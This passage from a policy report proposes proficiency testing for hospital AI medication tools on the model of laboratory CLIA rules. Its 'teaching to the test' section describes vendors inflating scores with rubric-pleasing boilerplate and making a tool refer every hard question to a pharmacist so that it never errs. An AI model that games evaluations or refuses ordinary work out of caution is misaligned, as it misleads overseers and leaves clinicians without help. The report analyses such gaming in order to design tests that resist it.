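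CMS had lifted the limits on 18 of the 48 laboratories by the time it compiled the list. It lifted half of these within about six weeks and all within about five months, although the regulation sets a minimum of six months. CMS does not explain the difference. Some laboratories may have passed further testing events before the limits took effect, and two had them lifted on the day they began.

Enforcement is also slow. In a later talk, Brandush said enforcement cases of all kinds took an average of 138 days before CMS reorganised the responsible office and 66 days afterwards, though the later average covers only 30 cases. Two failed events are usually four months apart. A laboratory that ignored a fault could therefore report wrong results for more than half a year before CMS stopped it.

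### Whether enforced testing improves laboratories

Congress made PT compulsory for most laboratories because it believed that testing with penalties would improve their work. The evidence fits that belief but does not prove it. Failure rates fell over roughly the first dozen years, most of all in doctors' offices and other small sites, many of which had never done PT.

Several other things could explain much of that improvement. Automated analysers replaced manual methods over the same years. Some of the worst laboratories gave up complex testing, which raised the average without improving any laboratory's work. Staff also got used to the format, and the disguised lead samples showed how much results on open samples can overstate a laboratory's performance. Citations rose from 1,263 in the two years to September 2021 to 1,538 in the next two, but that rise is also hard to interpret because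 the pandemic disrupted inspections during the earlier period.

Because the law applied to nearly every laboratory at about the same time, researchers had no untested group for comparison. An AI scheme could avoid this by starting in stages. Of the 40 hospitals, 20 drawn at random would join in the first year and the other 20 in the second. Pharmacists at each hospital would read 25 real answers a week from the beginning, so each group would supply 26,000 answers in the first year. If the hospitals were otherwise alike, that would be enough to detect a fall in serious errors from 2 percent to about 1.7 percent. Differences between hospitals would make the result less precise, but it would still be better evidence than anyone has for laboratories.

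### Who has to act when the medication tool fails

With the medication tool, one party may cause a fault that only another can repair. One workable division is for the hospital to protect its patients, whoever is to blame, and then for the party that controls the faulty part to repair it. The hospital has the first task because only it can tell its doctors to stop using an answer and find the patients who received a bad one.

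The operator can usually tell from the round's results whether the hospital or the vendor should deal with a missed case. It might treat the miss as the hospital's problem if fewer than a quarter of the hospitals on the same model version miss the case, and as the vendor's if more than half do. Otherwise, both should investigate.

| Where the fault is | Who repairs it | What stops | What doctors use meanwhile | What brings it back |
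|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's connections, policies or settings | Hospital, with the vendor's help | The affected kind of question at that hospital | Pharmacists and reference books | A short retest on saved cases |
| The vendor's instructions or software | Vendor | That version at every hospital | The previous version, if it passed | The 300 saved cases, plus new ones about the fault |
| The foundation model | Vendor, with the company behind the model | The affected kind of question at every hospital | Pharmacists and reference books | The 300 saved cases, plus new ones about the fault |

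Switching off the whole tool could hurt more patients than it protected, though it would be simpler. In an invented example, doctors make serious errors on 3 percent of medication questions without the tool, and the tool normally makes them on 2 percent. A fault in kidney dosing raises the tool's error rate to 12 percent on one question in 20, which brings its overall rate to 2.5 percent. If the hospital switches the tool off completely, the rate rises to 3 percent. If it switches the tool off only for kidney dosing questions, the rate falls to about 2.05 percent. Nobody knows the real rate for doctors working without the tool, which is a good reason for a hospital to measure it in advance.

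The fallback also takes preparation. Hospitals already rehearse for records system outages, and they could add the loss of the medication tool to the exercise. A doctor who has not calculated an enoxaparin dose by hand for two years may be slow at it, and a small hospital may have no pharmacist in the building at night.

The operator should report critical errors to the hospital before the round ends. If a hospital's tool describes methotrexate as a daily drug, for example, the operator should telephone that day, and the hospital should stop the tool from giving the affected answers within 24 hours. Appeals could follow the laboratory rule, so that a hospital or vendor disputing a result could keep using the tool until a new panel has reviewed the case, unless the error could kill someone.

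### A failure at one hospital

After Hospital B scores 21 out of 40 on the dangerous cases, its IT department checks the tool's connection to the laboratory results and finds that nobody ever set it up.

While the department builds the connection, the hospital stops the tool from answering questions about drugs whose dose depends on kidney function, and pharmacists answer them instead. If these make up 30 of the tool's 200 daily questions and each takes five minutes, pharmacists spend two and a half hours a day on them.

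The hospital then has to find the patients who may have been affected. It has run the tool for 90 days, so its logs hold about 2,700 answers of this kind. Software can compare the creatinine value in each answer with the laboratory's record for that day. If one answer in 20 used a value old enough to change the dose, a pharmacist has 135 answers to read, and the hospital contacts any patient still on the wrong dose. New York's advice to laboratories leaves this review to the director. An AI scheme could reasonably make it compulsory, because the logs make it much easier.

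Hospitals do not reliably find such faults by themselves. One computer scientist interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* had worked at an institution where a laboratory data system produced wrong results for six months. The fault came to light only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

Hospital B's tool does not need to stay off for six months, since the cause is known and the repair may take a day. A fair retest would be 40 dangerous cases from the saved set, with a pass mark of 26 right answers. A hospital whose true rate was back at the average of 75 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time, while one still at its old rate of 52 percent would pass about 8 percent of the time. Marking the retest would take an expert about seven hours. The hospital would then take the next full round as usual. If it failed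 that too, or failed two rounds in three, the tool should be switched off entirely until the hospital passed a round.

### A failure at all 40

The other failure is the faulty foundation-model update that gives every patient the same dose of enoxaparin. If one question in 200 concerns enoxaparin for a patient with failing kidneys, the 40 hospitals together receive 40 wrong answers a day. If the update arrives just after a round closes and nobody tests the new version, they will receive about 5,300 wrong answers before the next results arrive 19 weeks later. A check on the saved cases within two weeks would cut the number to about 560.

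The operator need not wait for a round to close before acting. If the first ten hospitals to respond all submit the same wrong dose for the same test patient, the operator has good reason to call the vendor that day.

If a scheme copied the laboratory rules exactly, the operator would send failure notices to all 40 hospitals. Each hospital would have to investigate and write a correction plan, but it could do little more than contact the vendor because it cannot repair the model. The vendor could at least go back to an older version or block the answer, but it would have no formal duty to do anything.

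CLIA leaves the same gap when a manufacturer ships a faulty calibrator, but there the FDA can act, because analysers and reagents are medical devices. The medication tool may not count as one. So the scheme has to write its own rule for the vendor, and the obvious place for it is the purchase contract. These terms would cover most of what is needed:

- Within one working day of notice, the vendor restores the last version that passed or switches off the affected answers at every customer, including hospitals outside the scheme.
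- The vendor tells all its customers what went wrong and from which date, and gives them a list of the affected answers.
- The vendor pays for the retest and for the pharmacists' time in reviewing patients.
- After two failures in a row, or two in three rounds, hospitals may withhold part of the fee and leave the contract without penalty, and the operator publishes the failures under the product's name.

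The vendor may be unable to restore the old version, because companies that make foundation models retire old models. In that case, the enoxaparin answers stay switched off.

Before the tool returns to use, it should pass the 300 saved cases, because a hurried repair can break something else. It should also answer 30 new and varied enoxaparin questions without a miss. A tool that still got one dose in ten wrong would pass this second test only about 4 percent of the time.

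The 40 hospitals should not get a failing grade for the vendor's fault. They still have to look for their own patients who received the wrong dose, and a hospital that does not do so within a set time should fail.

### Who could make anyone obey

The operator of a voluntary scheme can do little more than publish scores. The weakest participants would probably leave first, and the worst hospitals might never join. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum”* describes an incentive not to look for failures. Hospitals are not always liable for harm they say they never knew about, so a hospital that does not look may be better protected than one that does. The study's interviewees knew that models drift, but some described a fear of being left behind that outweighed their concern about drift.

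Several bodies have enough power over hospitals to change this:

| Who enforces | What they could take away | Reaches the vendor? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital accreditor | Accreditation | No | Inspects only every few years |
| Medicare, through its conditions of participation | All Medicare payment | No | Too severe to use over one tool |
| Insurers and other payers | Payment for work done with the tool | Indirectly | Seldom pay for the tool separately |
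| State government | A licence, or permission to use the tool | Possibly | Rules would differ between states |
| Hospitals, through contracts | Fees and renewal | Yes | Small buyers have little leverage |

The conditions of participation are the rules that a hospital must meet to treat Medicare patients. They already require a programme to track errors and improve quality, and CMS could add outside testing of clinical AI to that programme. But few hospitals could survive without Medicare, so a threat to expel one over its medication tool would not be believable. CLIA works better partly because CMS can stop a laboratory from running one group of tests and let it continue the others. An AI rule would need a similarly limited penalty, such as an order to switch off one tool.

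*Could AI Oversight in Labs Fall Under a CLIA Model* (Wallask, 2025) reports an expert's case for using CLIA to oversee AI, as a complement to the FDA. CMS also invited comments on updating the CLIA regulations, with a deadline of 14 September 2026 (CMS, *MLN Connects Newsletter*, 2026). But CLIA covers laboratories, so it would not apply to a doctor asking a model about naproxen on a ward.

Since 2012, Medicare has paid for CT, MRI and similar scans outside hospitals only when an approved body has accredited the supplier. A payer could likewise refuse to pay extra for an AI service unless the tool behind it undergoes external testing. For now this would affect few language models, since hospitals mostly buy them out of general funds.

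New York's laboratory programme shows that a state can run its own proficiency tests and issue its own orders to stop testing. A state with that experience might be a natural place to try a scheme for AI. If every state ran its own scheme, though, a vendor selling a tool in all 50 would object, with some justification, to facing 50 sets of test cases.

Contracts are the quickest route and the only one that reliably reaches the vendor. Most American hospitals buy supplies through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for many hospitals at once, so one of these could insert the clause for all the hospitals it represents. An accreditor could also add a sentence to its standards requiring hospitals to take part in an outside test where one exists, much as ISO 15189 does for laboratories in countries without a legal requirement. Neither step needs a new law.

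### What accreditors offer for AI now

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, is the most likely to write that sentence. It knows PT well because it also accredits laboratories. CMS renewed that authority in May 2024 for six years, the longest period the rules allow, according to the Federal Register (2024). As a laboratory accreditor, it must tell CMS within 30 days when it acts against a laboratory, and within 10 days when it finds a deficiency that puts patients in immediate jeopardy.

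Its approach to AI is much less strict. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance for hospitals on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, checks for bias and staff training. The two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. A hospital could follow all of the guidance and still have a tool that recommends the wrong dose of enoxaparin, because no outside body would have tested the tool's dosing recommendations.

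URAC, an accreditor best known for reviewing health insurers and pharmacies, started an AI accreditation in 2025 with separate tracks for developers and users. It too examines how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and risk oversight.

The American College of Radiology comes closest to examining what AI produces. Its ARCH-AI programme recognises imaging departments that attest to good practice, such as keeping an inventory of their AI tools and testing them locally before use. Its Assess-AI registry collects the outputs of imaging AI and compares them with the radiologists' reports. That could catch a sudden change across many sites, much as pooled pharmacist reviews could for the medication tool. But the comparison cannot show when the radiologist and the software are both wrong, and the sites see different patients. PT would add a test in which every participant receives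 the same cases with a concealed answer, which none of these programmes appears to provide.

Process reviews are still useful, since a good local check before installation would find a fault like Hospital B's missing connection. But a process review can confirm only that the hospital has a checking procedure, and a committee that meets monthly to approve a dashboard will satisfy most reviewers.

### Objections to private assurance bodies

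In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI planned a network of private laboratories that would evaluate models for developers and hospitals. Republican members of Congress objected that large technology companies and health systems, some of which sell AI themselves, would judge smaller rivals. They also feared that a private group would in effect become a regulator. The coalition responded by requiring its laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest and meet outside standards.

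The worry applies to PT too. Neither a hospital system that sells its own medication tool nor a foundation-model company should write the test cases. An operator that can publish failures also has power over a young company, which might lose most of its customers after one bad round. Critics are right that the operator needs an appeal process and open methods. But in 2026 the alternative is mostly vendors testing their own products, which is a worse conflict of interest.

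Laboratory PT has two protections that an AI scheme could copy immediately. American rules accept PT programmes only from non-profit organisations or government agencies and their agents. ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for organisations that run proficiency tests, requires them to show that they are competent and to identify threats to their impartiality. An operator could seek accreditation to that standard from its first year, though accreditation would not settle whether its experts' clinical judgements, such as those about enoxaparin, are right.

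Accreditors also need oversight. GAO, the watchdog that reports to Congress, describes a 2026 CMS rule that addresses conflicts of interest among Medicare's accrediting organisations and sets more consistent standards for them. According to GAO, CMS estimated the rule's annual cost at about $2.6 million, which is small compared with what accreditation costs hospitals. One concern behind the rule was that accreditors sell consulting to the facilities they inspect. For the same reason, the operator of an AI testing scheme should not sell advice on how to pass its rounds.

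The body that inspects an accreditor's work doesn't need great resources either. AABB, which accredits blood banks and other laboratories, publishes a summary comparing its own findings with those of CMS's re-inspections (AABB, 2025). An AI scheme could have a rival panel re-mark one round in ten.

### What it would cost, and who pays

Three rounds a year of 100 cases take about 4,400 expert hours for 40 hospitals, or 110 hours each. At an assumed $120 an hour, that is about $13,000 per hospital a year, not counting the operator's staff, software and legal costs. Writing cases takes 60 of the 110 hours, but would take only six hours per hospital if 400 hospitals shared the work. Marking stays at 50 hours per hospital unless software does most of it. If clinicians only checked for critical errors, at two minutes an answer, marking would take ten hours. With 400 hospitals, the cost of expert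 time would then fall to about $1,900 per hospital, plus the cost of settling the graders' disagreements.

Congress requires laboratories' certificate fees to cover the general cost of running CLIA, including the supervision of PT programmes and accreditors, according to the Federal Register. Laboratories buy their PT samples separately. If vendors paid for the AI scheme, the operator would depend on the companies it judges, as credit-rating agencies did when banks paid them to rate mortgage bonds before 2008. Charging hospitals would avoid that but create a milder problem, since hospitals might prefer whichever operator fails them least. CMS limits this problem for laboratories by setting common grading rules for all PT programmes. If there were two AI operators, they would similarly need a common pass mark and some shared cases.

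For a small hospital, staff time is probably a greater burden than the fee. Entering 300 test questions at three minutes each takes 15 hours a year, while a pharmacist who reads 25 real answers a week needs about 200 hours a year. Giving the hospital fewer test cases would save little time and make faults harder to detect. With 25 cases in a round, the standard deviation of its score is about seven points, so a fault that lowered the score by ten points would usually be hard to distinguish from chance. The hospital would do better to take the full set and share the weekly reading with similar hospitals. Fees could also rise with the number of questions that a hospital's doctors ask, as CLIA fees rise with the volume of testing.

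### Teaching to the test

Once scores affect contracts, vendors will work to raise them, and some of that work is welcome. If a vendor improves the tool's kidney dosing because the round includes many kidney cases, patients benefit, just as they would if a laboratory improved its potassium results because somebody was checking.

Other changes raise the score without improving the tool's judgement. A vendor that has read last year's rubrics could instruct the tool to mention the latest creatinine, recommend a blood count and advise calling a specialist in every answer. The extra lines would earn points on the naproxen case, but doctors would soon stop reading them. The one-strike rule for critical errors could also tempt vendors to make a tool send every hard question to a pharmacist, because such a tool will never make a critical error. The scheme penalises this through the twin cases, in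 which the safe answer is yes, and through the deduction for needless warnings.

Vendors will also concentrate on the subjects the operator tests. If the rounds never include antibiotics, a tool may get worse at antibiotics while its score rises. The operator should publish the broad subjects it covers but vary the mix from round to round, and keep a few cases in each round for subjects it has never tested.

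The best protection is a measure that vendors cannot train for, such as the pharmacists' weekly reading of real answers. If the average test score climbs from 86 to 93 percent over two years while serious errors in real answers stay at 2 percent, the vendors have probably trained for the test. The operator would then need to rewrite its cases, starting with the questions the tools get wrong on the wards.

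## What a passing score says about patient care

A hospital joins a proficiency testing scheme because it wants its patients to get the right drug at the right dose. If it passes a round, it learns that its medication tool answered most of 100 test questions well. Whether patients benefit also depends on what doctors ask, what the chart contains and what doctors do with the answers. Laboratories have a similar gap between test performance and patient benefit, and researchers have measured parts of it.

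### Laboratories that pass, and their patients

Buchta and colleagues acknowledge that there is little published evidence that taking part in EQA improves patient care or safety. There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether laboratories that do well on PT samples also measure patients' samples accurately.

Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, describes how New York State's inspectors, on their yearly visits, collected portions of blood samples that each laboratory had already analysed for patients. The state's laboratory then measured them again by a reference method. More than 200 laboratories supplied results. For theophylline, an asthma drug that becomes toxic not far above its effective level, every laboratory that proficiency testing had identified as poor was also unreliable on patients' samples, while 94 percent of those it had identified as sound were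 reliable.

The cholesterol results were similar. About 88 percent of patients' results were within 10 percent of the reference value, compared with about 85 percent of proficiency testing results. Errors put 6.8 percent of the patients' samples in the wrong risk category.

These figures are more encouraging than those for lead, where laboratories made about four times as many errors on disguised samples as on open ones. But theophylline and cholesterol suited such a study well, because both are stable and have reference methods. A pass is also weak evidence of how good a laboratory is. Of about 600 laboratories in New York's haematology programme, 78 percent had a perfect score and only two failed.

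An AI scheme could easily copy the New York check, because hospitals log every answer. An outside panel would mark a sample of each hospital's real answers, and the operator would then check whether the models at hospitals with low PT scores also gave doctors the most bad advice.

*Availability and analytical quality of hemoglobin A1c point-of-care testing* (Tollånes, Jenum and colleagues, 2020) linked the records of 22,778 Norwegians with type 2 diabetes to EQA data for their family doctors' offices. The patients' median HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over the past two or three months, was 6.9 percent. Patients of offices that took part in only one or two of the year's four EQA surveys had an HbA1c on average 0.17 percentage points higher than patients of offices that took part in all four. Each extra point on a scale of accuracy from 0 to 4 went with an HbA1c 0.04 percentage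 points lower. These differences are small, since doctors usually regard a change of about 0.5 percentage points as meaningful.

The more accurate offices were also more likely to have tested patients' feet for nerve damage and referred them to an eye specialist. An accurate blood test does not cause a foot examination, so the more accurate offices were probably better run in general. A PT score might help identify well-run hospitals, but a hospital that raised its score without improving anything else could not expect healthier patients as a result.

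A Dutch study connects proficiency test results to one medical decision, whether a patient with a suspected heart attack can safely go home. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, which emergency doctors measure on arrival and again an hour or two later to make that decision. *To rule-in, or not to falsely rule-out, that is the question* (van Schrojenstein Lantman, Grobben and colleagues, 2024) used EQA data to estimate how much analysers' results scatter, then simulated the effect on 3,289 real patients' first results. In the simulation, when a patient's troponin rose enough over one hour to need treatment, the patient was wrongly cleared 0.0001 percent of the time with precise analysers and 2.1 percent with imprecise ones. Emergency doctors in an earlier survey said they would accept at most 1 percent. Only 30.7 percent of the analysers met the precision limit for ruling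 out a heart attack after one hour.

The harm was simulated, and real doctors also look at symptoms and heart tracings. Still, the link between score and patient is much closer than in Norway, because the team derived its limit from the decision doctors make. The team also advises hospitals with imprecise analysers to wait two hours between samples until the analysers improve, which cut false clearances to 0.01 percent in the simulation. Similarly, a hospital whose medication tool scored badly on kidney cases could have a pharmacist check those answers and keep using the tool as before for other cases.

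### Errors before and after the analysis

Rej lists how a proficiency testing sample's path through a laboratory differs from a patient sample's. A doctor orders the patient's test, somebody draws and labels the blood, and the result goes to a person who will act on it. The proficiency testing sample comes by post in an unusual vial and enters the process late, and the laboratory usually reports its result on a special form. Only the analysis and the calculation of the result are nearly the same for both.

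Most laboratory errors happen in the steps that differ between proficiency testing and patient care. Plebani and Carraro (1997), in *Mistakes in a stat laboratory*, and Plebani (2007), in *Errors in a Stat Laboratory*, used the same method ten years apart. In each study, doctors and nurses in four hospital departments reported every result that looked wrong for three months, and a laboratory physician investigated. van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023), in *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory*, analysed incident reports at a Dutch university hospital. *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics* counted errors at an Ethiopian hospital.

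| Study | Errors counted | Before analysis | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plebani and Carraro | Mistakes that clinicians noticed | 68.2% | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Plebani | 160 confirmed errors in 51,746 analyses | 61.9% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| van Moll and colleagues | 327 incident reports | 77.1% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics* | 55,407 errors, including incomplete request forms | 77.9% | 2.4% | 19.8% |

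The shares depend on what a study counts. The Ethiopian team counted missing details on request forms, and none of the 12,402 forms gave the patient's clinical history. Plebani and Carraro found that 74 percent of errors had no effect on the patient's outcome, while 6.4 percent were associated with inappropriate care or a wrong change of treatment.

PT is still right to focus on the analysis. According to van Moll and colleagues, most errors in the 1980s arose during analysis, and better quality control inside and outside the laboratory helped reduce them. Errors during analysis are also more likely to cause serious harm than errors before it. In the Dutch reports, 18 percent of errors during analysis had major or disastrous consequences, compared with 4 percent of errors before it and 27 percent of errors after it. A lost tube usually means a delay and another blood draw, but a wrong number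 can go unnoticed because it looks like any other result.

The medication tool has the same three stages. Before it answers, a doctor may have the wrong patient's chart open or leave out what the patient said at the bedside. Afterwards, the doctor may misread the answer, ignore it or follow bad advice. PT tests only the middle stage and any connections the test case passes through.

### The same models alone and in people's hands

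The best measurement of how people question a model and use its answers comes from a randomised trial with members of the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave them invented medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

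When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, so about a quarter of the models' ability was lost before or during the conversation. Roughly half of the relevant conditions that did come up were then missing from the participant's final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation,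 only about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Two tests without real users failed to predict these failures. The models often scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions matched to scenarios where people using them scored below 20 percent. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3 percent of the time, but their results on a scenario did little to predict how real people would do on it. This is a good reason for PT operators not to rely on a language model to play the doctor.

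The trial ran in late 2024, and today's models ask better questions and give clearer answers. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better models will narrow the gap or widen it. Doctors also know which facts matter, so the gap should be smaller for them than for the public.

### Doctors who use AI advice

*AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI second opinions, reviews trials in which clinicians used AI. In the first, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those using their usual resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a second trial, 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes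 per case, and they still did no better than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) had clinicians consult an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Clinicians did better with either method than with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

Doctors have begun to gain from AI advice, at least on written cases, but they are less good at rejecting bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Good AI predictions raised this by 2.9 points, and deliberately biased ones lowered it by 11.3. Adding pictures of what the AI had relied on barely helped, as biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. That AI read X-rays and was not a language model, but fluent text may be harder to resist. *AI Consilium* cites another experiment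 in which explanations written by a language model and containing errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a randomised evaluation in urological cancer, found both effects.

A rough calculation shows how much these habits matter for the medication tool. Suppose the tool gets 75 percent of dangerous questions right when the operator writes them, but only 40 percent when doctors leave out something important, which they do in one question in ten. Suppose also that doctors follow nine in ten of the right answers and catch three in ten of the wrong ones. About 73 percent of their decisions will then be right. If the vendor raises the PT score by ten points, to 85, the share of right decisions rises by 5.4 points. If doctors instead learn to catch seven in ten wrong answers, it rises by 11.4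 points with no change to the tool.

### Average accuracy and dangerous errors

Even a good test of the answers can leave a hospital with a misleading average. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to real harm. The team ran every model in six set-ups, with different supporting material:

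| Set-up | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk or unsafe errors made with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Simple search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Search and reasoning in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Notes by clinicians who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same notes plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

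In the sixth setup, the team filled the models' input with as much retrieved text as would fit. Accuracy was 74.0 percent, hardly better than with the question alone.

The paper's title claims more than these figures support. High-risk errors make up 40 to 47 percent of all errors in every row of the table, and they mostly fall as accuracy rises. The exception is the pair of search methods, where the more elaborate search was more accurate but led to more high-risk errors, including more that the models repeated consistently. A hospital that chose between them by average score would have picked the slightly more dangerous one.

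High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, 53 to 97 percent of the models made a high-risk error when given only the question. Those 15 questions, 7.5 percent of the test, must account for at least a third of all the high-risk errors. A PT round that omitted such topics would make every hospital look much safer than it is. Once the operator finds such a question, it should therefore write new cases on the same subject for later rounds.

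Doctors cannot rely on a tool's apparent certainty to spot these errors. Wind and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how consistently it gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. When the model was given only the question, its confidence averaged 94.9 percent for right answers and 87.8 percent for high-risk wrong ones.

### What has to run beside the test

Laboratories combine proficiency testing with other checks, and the medication tool needs its own version of each. Internal quality control catches sudden local faults. Pharmacists who read a sample of live answers can see what doctors ask and, if they also check the prescriptions that followed, whether doctors took the advice. Any question can lead to an incident report, but only if somebody notices a problem. A registry collects the same data from many hospitals, as the American College of Radiology's does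 for imaging AI, and an outcome study follows what happens to patients.

Each row of the table gives one failure and the method likely to find it first.

| Failure of the medication tool | Found first by | What a PT round would show |
|---|---|---|
| The link to laboratory results breaks overnight | Internal quality control: the morning control question | A low score, up to 19 weeks later |
| The hospital's kidney-dosing policy is out of date, and its own pharmacists believe it | PT | Missed kidney cases |
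| An announced update gives every patient the same enoxaparin dose | The saved PT cases, before release | Missed cases at every hospital |
| Doctors leave out the aspirin that patients buy for themselves | Review of live answers with the visit notes | Nothing, because the operator supplies the facts |
| Doctors dismiss correct warnings about methotrexate | Review of live answers with the prescriptions | Nothing |
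| Tired doctors accept wrong doses | A simulation with planted errors | Nothing |
| A doctor asks with the wrong patient's chart open | Incident report | Nothing |
| One drug combination produces dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers | Incident reports from all 40 hospitals | Almost certainly nothing |
| Doctors reject one product's doses far more often than other products' | Registry | Perhaps a lower score, if the cases cover those doses |
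| The guideline itself harms frail patients | Outcome study | A pass, because the reference answer follows the guideline |

The chance of catching the dangerous advice about the rare drug combination depends on how many answers are covered. Forty hospitals asking 200 questions a day each would ask about 2.9 million a year, and the advice would appear about 29 times. The year's three PT rounds contain 12,000 answers and would have about an 11 percent chance of including it, even if their cases matched real questions. The pharmacists' sample of 52,000 answers would have a 41 percent chance. If staff reported only one case in ten, the hospitals together would still have about three reports.

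Incident reports are much worse at catching doctors' own mistakes. Of the 327 Dutch reports, two involved a clinician who had not read a result and one involved a clinician who had misinterpreted it. Yet van Moll and colleagues cite an American study of malpractice claims in which misinterpreted tests played a part in 37 percent of the diagnostic errors. People seldom report mistakes they don't know they made, so a doctor who follows a plausible but wrong dose recommendation will not file a report. In the table, that failure is therefore tested by simulation.

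A registry for medication tools could compare the dose each tool recommended with the dose the doctor ordered. This would need no expert time, and 40 hospitals would supply up to 8,000 comparisons a day. Like the radiology registry, it would miss errors that doctors and the tool share, such as the wrong enoxaparin dose if doctors everywhere accepted it.

Outcome studies measure what patients care about, but they need very large numbers of patients. Suppose 2 percent of patients bleed seriously on the right dose of enoxaparin and 4 percent on too high a dose, and a better tool cuts wrong doses from 10 to 5 percent of patients. Serious bleeding would fall from 2.2 to 2.1 percent. A study would need about 330,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall, but about 430 in each group to detect the change in wrong doses. Researchers should count wrong doses where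 the link between dose and harm is already well established.

### Whether a certificate reassures too much

Proficiency testing could leave patients worse off even if it improves the tool. Suppose 2 percent of the tool's answers contain a serious error and doctors catch half of them, so 1 percent get through. Testing leads to repairs that cut the error rate to 1.7 percent. But the hospital now displays a certificate, and doctors who trust it catch only 40 percent of the errors. The share that gets through is then 1.7 × 0.6, or 1.02 percent, slightly more than before.

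The effect on managers could be larger. A committee with a certificate may decide that it no longer needs to pay a pharmacist to read live answers. That reading is the most likely way to find two of the problems in the table, and a PT round would show neither. The certificate would also cover only the middle stage of the process, but most people would take it to mean that the tool is safe to use. The clinicians in Jabbour's study followed bad advice without a certificate, and there seems to be no direct evidence on how much less careful one would make them.

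Hospitals already trust these tools. Many told California's attorney general that they relied on the vendor's own assessment, and hundreds used Epic's sepsis alert before an outside evaluation exposed its faults. Even a weak test is better than the vendor's word if the operator running it has no product to sell, because that operator can publish a failure and withdraw a pass. A hospital that declines to join a testing scheme because a pass might mislead will probably keep using the tool with even less information.

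A passing score is useful to the committee that buys the tool, which otherwise has little besides the vendor's brochure. The case for relying on it is weaker at the bedside, where a doctor without a certificate to trust might check the dose. A sensible scheme would therefore send full results, including the number of dangerous cases missed, to the committee and the pharmacists, and forbid vendors to show doctors a badge. Doctors would see only a warning on subjects where the tool had done badly. Each pass would name the version tested and expire when the vendor changed the tool.

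An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Doctors would answer medication questions using a tool that gives some wrong answers planted by researchers. One group would be told nothing about testing, another that the vendor says it tested the tool, and a third that the tool passed an independent test. In the example above, the benefit of PT disappears if the share of errors that doctors catch falls from 50 to about 41 percent. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 480 planted errors per group, or 60 doctors with eight each, and somewhat more because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. If the third group caught as many errors as the second, there would be much less reason to fear that a passing score adds to false trust at the bedside.

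The experiment would not show whether managers have pharmacists read fewer answers after a pass. The operator could study that with the staged start, in which half of the hospitals join a year before the rest. It would record how many live answers each hospital's pharmacists read once the study stops paying for that work. If the hospitals with a pass cut back faster than the others, the scheme should make continued reading a condition of the next pass.

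## What the FDA and other regulators require and are considering

Hospitals can ignore a voluntary certificate, but a regulator could require the test or accept its results as evidence. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the FDA, which reviews medical devices before companies sell them and can act against faulty ones afterwards. However, its authority over clinical language tools covers only those that count as medical devices, and the medication tool at the 40 hospitals probably isn't one.

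### Which tools count as medical devices

Software becomes a medical device in American law through its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Using AI doesn't by itself make it one. In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition, including programs that run a hospital's administration, store patients' records or encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. Software that supports clinical decisions is also exempt if it meets four conditions:

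1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's chart or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The medication tool reads charts and answers clinicians, so it meets the first three conditions fairly easily. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what it displays. A doctor at Hospital B can see the problem if the answer gives the creatinine as 0.9 and adds that the result is three months old. She can't if it gives only a dose of 40 milligrams, and the vendor then has a weaker claim to the exemption. A version that answered patients would fail the third condition whatever it displayed.

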